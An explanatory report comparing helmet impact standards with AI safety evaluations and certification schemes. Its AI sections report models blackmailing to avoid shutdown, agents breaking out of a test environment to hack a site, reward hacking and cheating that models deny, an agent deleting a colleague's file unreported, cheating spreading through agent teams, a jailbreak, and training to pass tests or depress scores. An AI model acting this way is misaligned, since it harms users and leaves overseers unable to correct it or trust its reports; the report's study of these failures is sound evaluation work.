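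Bicycle standards have changed more slowly. The European one, EN 1078, prescribes only straight impacts and limits only linear acceleration, according to *A Review of Cyclist Head Injury, Impact Characteristics and the Implications for Helmet Assessment Methods*, which calls current standards outdated. A European working group has proposed an oblique test with three impact points, based on reconstructions of 1,024 bicycle accidents, and has been developing a headform with realistic inertia and friction. Halldin co-wrote one evaluation of that headform, *Oblique impact responses of Hybrid III and a new headform* (Yu, Halldin and Ghajari, 2022). His company has an interest in the choice of headform, but one with lower friction should, if anything, make MIPS look less effective.

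The United States hasn't changed its rule since the Consumer Product Safety Commission finished it in 1998. The rule covers helmets made since March 1999. The institute's *Bicycle Helmet Standards* explains that a laboratory drops the helmet 2 m onto a flat anvil and 1.2 m onto a hemisphere and a kerbstone, and the measured acceleration must stay below 300 g. A maker can add an anti-rotation system, but it earns no credit in the official test. The European standard allows thinner foam, and helmets built to it often fail the American impact tests, so it isn't stricter overall.

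### Hitting the same spots every time

webBikeWorld describes 12 specified target points on an ECE 22.06 helmet, each of which the laboratory must hit to within 10 mm. Fixed points make results easier to compare between laboratories, but, like Virginia Tech's published ones, they let a maker tune the foam where the blows will land and save weight or money elsewhere.

A maker who got the foam right only around the twelve test points could still cover a substantial part of the helmet. Hurt and colleagues found that a 6-foot drop crushes between 6 and 9 square inches of liner, so the foam would have to be right over a patch of that size around each point.

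There seems to be no published evidence that motorcycle helmet makers have reinforced the ECE points. The closest evidence comes from bicycle helmets. *Differences in impact performance of bicycle helmets during oblique impacts* (Bland, McNally and Rowson, 2018) found that some liners were thinner at the front rim, probably because the standards don't test there. Cyclists often hit that part of the helmet. Bliven and colleagues cite a study of 696 bicycle helmets in which 47 per cent of the impacts to the front were close to the rim. The thinner liners are evidence that makers saved material outside the tested area, but not that they strengthened particular points inside it.

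Anti-rotation liners have also had gaps. The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute found that most early MIPS liners stopped short of the back of the helmet to make room for the fitting system, and left a quarter or more of the inside uncovered.

### What happens in real crashes

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether riders with MIPS, WaveCel or a similar system suffer fewer brain injuries in crashes than riders in comparable helmets without one. The case for these systems rests on laboratory tests and on the evidence that rotation injures brains, which are good reasons to expect some benefit but don't show how large it is. Johnson called the effect in real crashes "uncertain" and hoped that studies of riders would one day settle it.

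Such a study would have to be large. Suppose one in ten cyclists who crash and hit their heads has a concussion, and the liner prevents a fifth of these. Researchers would need about 3,200 such cyclists in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to record which liner each helmet had, and account for the possibility that people who pay extra for a liner ride differently. Concussion is also hard to diagnose, because no scan or other single objective test can establish whether someone has had one.

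MIPS says its system was in 12.6 million helmets by 2021, so sales are no longer an obstacle. *Traumatic Head and Brain Injuries in Helmeted Motorcycle Crashes* (2025) concludes that the new oblique tests for motorcycle helmets in ECE 22.06, Snell's 2025 standard and the second version of FIM's rules all "fail to correctly assess" the risk of rotational brain injury.

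## AI safety tests: what a pass shows and how training for the test changes it

The result of an AI evaluation depends partly on the test set-up, as it does in an oblique helmet test. Developers can also train a model on cases like those in the test, much as a helmet maker can tune foam for published impact points. A pass after such training is weaker evidence of how the model will behave when people use it.

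### From a scenario to a score

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests whether an AI will use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The test has the same parts as most AI safety evaluations.

1. Researchers write a scenario. In one version, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair.
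2. They build the test set-up, or harness, which is the software around the model. It determines the model's instructions, the tools it can use and how much it remembers from one step to the next.
3. They run the scenario many times, because the same model can respond differently each time.
4. A grader decides whether the model misbehaved in each run. The grader may be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model.
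5. The researchers calculate a score, usually the percentage of runs in which the model misbehaved.
6. Someone sets a threshold, the score at which a model passes or at which its developer must act.

Other evaluations measure what a model can do, and their thresholds work differently from a helmet's limit on peak g. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. Typical thresholds in these policies are the ability to help someone develop biological weapons and the ability to automate AI research. A helmet that exceeds its limit fails, but a developer that adds strong enough safeguards may still release a model that reaches a capability threshold.

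Small details in the definition of a score can change what it means. The security company Gray Swan tests how well models' safeguards resist attempts to get help with chemical weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, a failure rate of 1.4 per cent, which is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, someone who made 50 would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

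### What 210 benchmarks measure

Many evaluations are benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and compared them with how engineers measure risk in older fields.

| Feature | Benchmarks with it |
|---|---|
| Use a fixed set of test data | 186 (89%) |
| Test only for known risks, with triggers chosen in advance | 170 (81%) |
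| Rely mainly or only on a pass or fail rate | 166 (79%) |
| Test single exchanges instead of longer conversations | 143 (68%) |
| Tie their definitions to an outside framework, regulation or standard | 79 (38%) |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 (17%) |
| Give a principled reason for those levels | 14 (7%) |

Only two of the 210 benchmarks tested for unforeseen failures. When a benchmark reports only a failure rate, a rude reply can count as much as instructions for a weapon. Yu and colleagues want benchmark designers to justify their severity levels, and mention the Abbreviated Injury Scale as an example from medicine.

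Their most useful proposal is to take account of exposure, as Virginia Tech's STAR score does for head impacts. For harmful requests, their formula is:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, with refusal rates from one benchmark and a large collection of real conversations.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Harmful answers per million requests |
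|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The last column is calculated from the formula. The paper instead prints 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which must be errors and put the two in the wrong order. With the correct figures, the highest failure rate is about nine times the lowest, but the expected number of harmful answers varies by a factor of about 800. The formula assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as those in the benchmark. It also leaves out severity, and one answer that encourages self-harm may do more damage than many answers with sexual content.

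Even a low failure rate can be expensive. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed 0.6 per cent of the copyright cases in one benchmark. Yu and colleagues multiplied this rate by rough estimates of how often users make such requests (1 per cent), how often an infringement leads to a legal claim (0.2 per cent), how many queries a medium-sized platform receives a year (3.6 million) and the average damages (about $31,600). The result is around $14,000 a year. Four of the five numbers come from outside the benchmark, so a company can't use a benchmark score alone to work out what its failures will cost.

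Yu and colleagues also built a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave responses below the "good" level 12.5 per cent of the time. But the researchers estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Their figures also imply about 20 times as many of these interactions with GPT-5.6 Sol, so its potential harm per interaction was lower. A regulator needs the total to decide where to act first, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per interaction.

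These are estimates of exposure to poor answers, and the team did not observe harm to any teenager. The grader was an AI model that agreed exactly with an expert on only 77 per cent of 30 sampled responses. The counts in the review are approximate because the team classified the benchmarks by hand. The review also counts a benchmark that hardly anyone uses the same as one that every major developer runs, so its percentages describe the benchmarks researchers have published better than the ones companies rely on.

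### Training for the blackmail test

A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the point of the blackmail test was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). The test was not meant to estimate how often AI systems will blackmail people. Anthropic's researchers have also trained a model to pass the test and described what happened.

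Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested the model in three kinds of scenario, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average it misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs. They then generated tens of thousands of new scenarios with a similar structure and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This training reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

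Training on transcripts in which the assistant also explained the ethical reasons for its choice worked better, reducing the rate of misbehaviour on the test to about 3 per cent, or about 1 per cent with a larger set. But training on the test-like scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated audits, which look for many other kinds, so the test alone made the problem look closer to solved than it was. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

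The same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after training it on the artificial scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike those scenarios it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Both models would have earned a certificate based on the blackmail test.

Broader training worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These conversations look quite different from the test, because the assistant itself faces no temptation and has no tools to misuse. Yet just 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of them improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model trained on them did best on an older version of the broad audit. The quality of the advice also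 mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

In another experiment, a model was trained on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

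So the same score can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how the developer achieved it. A low rate of misbehaviour means more if the model never trained on anything like the test. Certifiers would therefore need to ask what the training included, while helmet laboratories don't have to ask anything similar about foam. Keeping the test questions secret, as Gray Swan does, prevents a model from memorising them. But it wouldn't have prevented the problem at Anthropic, where the researchers trained the model on new scenarios that resembled the test.

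These experiments used small and medium-sized models from one company, so they don't show how often this happens elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as a particular trick that gets round a model's safeguards. They also acknowledge that Opus 4.5's perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't guarantee that it is safe in other situations.

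In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

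Basing a test on a real incident is good practice, because that kind of failure has happened at least once. The fall from 48 per cent to zero is impressive, but anyone who relies on it should ask whether GPT-6 Astra trained on similar tasks. If it did, OpenAI may have fixed either the general problem or only the version in its test.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games with no instructions, shows the effect of the test set-up most clearly. The non-profit ARC Prize runs it and scores each model by how efficiently it finishes the games compared with people. It measures ability, not safety, but the set-up also affects tests of dangerous abilities.

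In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products, which keep the reasoning and summarise old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games then rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used a standard approach for every company to keep the comparison fair.

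Both had a point, and ARC Prize now publishes scores from two set-ups. The standard set-up gives every model the same basic software, while the adapted one lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. GPT-6 Astra's best scores are 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

OpenAI publicised the higher figure, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the company for doing so. The headline is only partly right, because OpenAI's best score on the standard set-up had also risen, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months, which the set-up can't explain. But comparing 7.8 with 99.9 per cent, as many people did, mixes the improvement in the model with the change in software.

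The newest models show that the set-up can also change who wins.

| | Adapted set-up | Standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 79% |

The higher scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, and Claude's evidently comes from an adapted set-up too. Two November 2026 posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, give the standard scores. OpenAI's model leads by about two points on one set-up, and Anthropic's leads by almost nine on the other.

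Another setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Depending on this setting, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up and between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one. A certificate that named only the model would leave out choices that can change the score by 45 points.

The right set-up depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, evaluators should use the best set-up they can build, because a capable attacker will do the same and a weak set-up would make the model look safer than it is. To find out how a product treats its customers, they should test the product as customers receive it. A standard set-up is best for comparing models, though it may disadvantage one developer's models.

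### Wrong answers about voting

A dispute before the American elections of November 2026 shows what can happen when people use a different version from the one tested. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots conducted for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 per cent of their answers about the practicalities of voting were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

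Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, through which programmers build Claude into their own software, and that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The objection is reasonable in principle, because a company can add instructions, web searches or links to official voting information to its public chatbot, and the developer interface may include none of these.

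The non-profit replied that it had found comparable results on Claude's public website. If it asked the same questions there, the choice of interface explains little of Claude's high error rate. The results from the developer interface would matter even if the public chatbot did better, because people also use Claude through other companies' products. The simplest fix would be to report results for each interface separately, as ARC Prize does with its two set-ups.

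Microsoft responded that it had improved Copilot's election answers. That is good for voters, but October's score may no longer describe the product.

The test also didn't measure harm. A wrong deadline matters most to someone who relies on it and doesn't check. In an AP-NORC survey (October 2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21 per cent of American adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. That suggests wide exposure, but the question wasn't about voting logistics, and these two percentages aren't enough to calculate how many people lost their chance to vote.

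### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its public tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent passes the check on its work without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and runs every variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

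| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The lowest figures may come from only a few runs, so the order of the top two means little, but the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. Two of Google's models also differ nearly eightfold, so a buyer can't safely judge a model by the company that made it.

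An earlier British test had bleaker results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The two results are compatible. The British test dates from July, before several of the models Gray Swan ranked came out, and it used different tasks. Also, a model that cheats once in a hundred runs still counts as a model that cheats, even though it would rank near the top of Gray Swan's table.

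Gray Swan's score is an average over the 25 scenarios, not weighted by how often such situations arise in real work. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on 8,000 of a million tasks if every task offered the same opportunities to cheat as the test, but most ordinary tasks probably offer fewer. A harmless shortcut also counts the same in the score as the loss of a colleague's files.

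A low cheating rate is still worth having if small cheats are a sign of worse behaviour. Cawley (2026) reports that argument in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and InternetUA mentions an August Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues are a reason not to infer from a low rate that a model behaves well in general. Teaching a model to behave well in one kind of test did not make it behave well elsewhere, so a developer could probably train a model not to cheat in scenarios like Gray Swan's without removing its other bad habits.

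Gray Swan's figures may also be a poor guide to agents that work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and the rate reached 94 per cent when that cheat had succeeded. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated.

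The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a fresh problem with no record of anyone else's attempts, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Testing these agents one at a time would have given an evaluator little warning of this, so companies that use teams of agents need tests of the whole team.

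### A limit based on perplexity

Some developers want a measure that doesn't depend on scenarios and graders. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company could go beyond each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

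Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The evaluator shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. Perplexity can be measured without judging what counts as misbehaviour, and it can still improve after a model has scored 100 per cent on a test like ARC-AGI-3.

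Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

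That last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or finding security flaws without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Gaming is also a bigger worry than in most tests, because a company that wants to avoid the limit has a reason to make its model look worse. It might train the model to predict the chosen texts slightly less accurately, with little effect on anything else.

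Yu and colleagues add that perplexity measures how well a model fits particular texts and doesn't directly measure the risk of harm. This limitation matters less for OpenAI's proposal, which uses perplexity to decide when a company must show that its safeguards are good enough. Evidence about the safeguards would still have to come from other tests.

Like peak g, perplexity is easy to measure precisely but may predict harm poorly. Researchers would need to check it against what models can do, especially after reinforcement learning.

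### Scores and real harm

An AI equivalent of the concussion studies that checked Virginia Tech's ratings would follow models with very different scores, such as those at the top and bottom of Gray Swan's table, through similar work and measure each model's rate of harmful incidents per task. None of the evaluations described here does this. Yu and colleagues complain that benchmark scores usually aren't calibrated against results in the field. They name MEDFAIR as a notable exception because it links fairness measures to established measures of clinical performance, but those measures don't record injuries to patients.

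Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* provides some raw material for a field study. It presents 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, gathered from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier rated 41 per cent of the incidents as negligible, 38 per cent as minor, 17 per cent as significant and 3.4 per cent (121 incidents) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

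The reports are unverified, and people who post on programming sites aren't typical users. More importantly, nobody can turn the reports into rates without knowing how much work each model did. The most popular model could easily attract the most complaints even if it were the safest. Developers' usage records contain much of the missing information, so a good study would probably need their cooperation.

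The collection can still help evaluators decide what to test. Only 217 reports, or 6 per cent, were labelled as reward hacking. The largest named category was overeagerness, with 1,566 reports, and 622 reports involved destructive actions. An incident can have several labels, and Gray Swan's broad definition of cheating would include some incidents not labelled as reward hacking. But if the reports are roughly representative, agents that do more than they were asked deserve at least as much attention as agents that cheat on their checks.

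### The case for imperfect tests

Despite these weaknesses, there are good reasons to keep testing. The British institute, UK AISI, accepts that evaluations can't show with confidence that a system is safe, but argues that they encourage developers to make their systems safer. It adds that independent evaluators can check companies' claims without the same conflicts of interest. InternetUA notes that most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own evaluations, so even a flawed outside test gives buyers something to compare with the developers' results.

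The blackmail test shows how a narrow test can lead to a general improvement. When Claude 4 failed it, Anthropic's researchers concluded that nearly all the model's safety training had been ordinary chat, which hadn't prepared it to act on its own with tools. They added tool descriptions to some of the training conversations. The tools weren't useful for the users' requests, but the model's behaviour in the test scenarios improved faster than without them. Anthropic could learn this only because it used the failure to investigate the model and kept separate audits to check whether the remedy had worked.

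Failures are also easier to interpret than passes. A model that blackmails an imaginary engineer will do so in at least one situation, whereas a model that doesn't may have learned to recognise that kind of story. A test can therefore justify holding back a model that fails badly, even when a pass is not enough to call a model safe. Similarly, the DOT standard is most useful for exposing novelty helmets.

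## AI certification: who tests, who pays and whose standard applies

A failed test keeps an AI model from the public only if someone has the power to block its release. In Europe and the United States, no single body has that power over every system, and none of the main schemes has a numerical pass mark like the 400 g limit for DOT helmets. The European law and the American state laws leave most of the testing to developers.

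The European Union has a general AI law, the AI Act. Three American states have laws on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and the federal government examines some of these models before release. Companies can also pay for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or let outside researchers work inside the company for a time as "embedded assessors".

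| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who pays | What the public sees | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU law and European standards bodies | Usually the maker, sometimes an outside body | The maker | A declaration and, for many systems, a database entry | Fines or removal from the market |
| State laws | The developer, within limits set by law | The developer; in Illinois also an auditor from 2028 | Mainly the developer | The developer's safety framework | Fines |
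| Federal framework | The federal government | Federal agencies | The government | Very little | Possibly a delayed or restricted release |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Two international standards bodies | A certification company | The company it certifies | The certificate | No certificate, or its withdrawal |
| Embedded assessors | The company and the assessor, by contract | The assessor | Varies | A report, often with redactions | Nothing automatic |

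### Europe's late standards

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or recognise faces. Under Article 43, most makers of these systems certify their own products, as helmet makers do for the DOT label, through a procedure called internal control. The maker checks its quality management, technical documentation and design process against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark.

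The rule is stricter for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their makers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied either harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they must pay a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, to do the assessment. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

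So the harmonised standards affect who does the testing as well as what a system must do. The Act also presumes that a system built to these standards meets the requirements they cover. Without the standards, a maker has to decide for itself what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a regulator may later disagree.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed its April 2025 deadline. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Makers could hardly prepare for unfinished standards, but the delay means people applying for jobs or loans will wait longer for the law's protection.

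Once the rules apply, a notified body's certificate for a biometric system will last up to four years. The body can suspend or withdraw it, and a "substantial modification" of the system requires a new assessment. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't need anyone's approval before release. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions, including one for developers that have looked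 for a qualified evaluator without success. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

### Fifteen days in California, three in New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The law lists subjects the framework has to cover but lets each company set its own thresholds. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore limit its risk of violating the framework by committing to less. Makers of DOT helmets certify their own products, but they can't change the limit on peak g.

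New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, compares it with California's law. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours. The difference matters little to a company covered by both laws, which must meet the earlier deadline anyway.

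New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and far less for the leading developers. The European maximum of 3 per cent is at least fifteen times as large a share. The state laws probably influence developers more through publicity and the threat of lawsuits than through fines.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and could make it much harder for a company to publish a framework and ignore it. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its framework will pass one that follows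 a weak framework, so the audits will be more useful if the auditor can also criticise the framework.

### Thirty days before release

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the US government access to top models for up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

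A company that has watched the government take a rival's products off the market will not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. The government's voluntary testing of AI models therefore resembles type approval, except that outsiders can't tell what a model must do to pass. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not explain how the framework works. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing detailed tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons could be dangerous. But the government could publish the procedure, the kinds of risk it considers and the grounds for holding a model back without revealing any test questions.

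Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release but has no power to stop them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that got round OpenAI's safeguards against the model's use in cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had hired had confirmed this, but the institute was unable to verify the final version. Transformer concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word for the model's safety, which is a little too strong given the outside testers, even though OpenAI had hired them. The institute's test was still useful, since OpenAI says it repaired a fault the test had found. For the public to rely on that repair, the institute would have had to test the released version.

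### Certifying a company or a model

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023, requires companies to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct mistakes. A certification company reviews the documents, interviews staff and checks that they follow the procedures. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

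An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't include a score for any model. A company could assess the risk that its agents will cheat, record its decision to accept that risk, and keep its certificate even if its agents cheated in half of Gray Swan's test runs. The certificate would be accurate, but a customer who took it to mean that the agents don't cheat would be wrong, like the parents who thought a football helmet's NOCSAE mark covered concussion. The certificate also doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the Act's harmonised standards.

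Few schemes certify measured behaviour. AILuminate, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, is a step in that direction because it tests how an AI system responds to a set of prompts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), MLCommons runs the test privately and keeps some prompts in reserve to rotate in. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exact prompts, though they can still train on similar ones.

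Safety depends on more than a model's behaviour. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, it matters whether a company's monitoring covers every place where it uses the model, and how staff respond to a warning. A company may also use a model internally for months before outsiders test the finished version. Apollo Research says the problem behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such late tests could not have caught it.

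A good procedure can prevent harm that no test of the finished model would reveal, but it can't establish that the model behaves well. Buyers need evidence about both the procedure and the model's behavior, and a certificate should make clear which it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 and the state laws mainly concern procedures. The AI Act requires both quality management and an accurate, robust system, but under internal control the maker judges its own compliance.

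### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Embedded assessors are supposed to see both the company and the model. In September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's staff had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic can't publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so METR examines the evidence and publishes reasoned conclusions.

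Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

As written, these terms are much better than the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out sixteen days later, measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This time Anthropic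 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public saw less of the evidence, even though METR had seen far more of it than the earlier reviewers. They had read only one internal report, so their review contained fewer secrets.

METR could at least disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its access also produced information the public would not otherwise have had. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

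The public sentence was technically consistent with the private estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close that estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside assessor is especially useful when a company has to judge a borderline result against its own limit.

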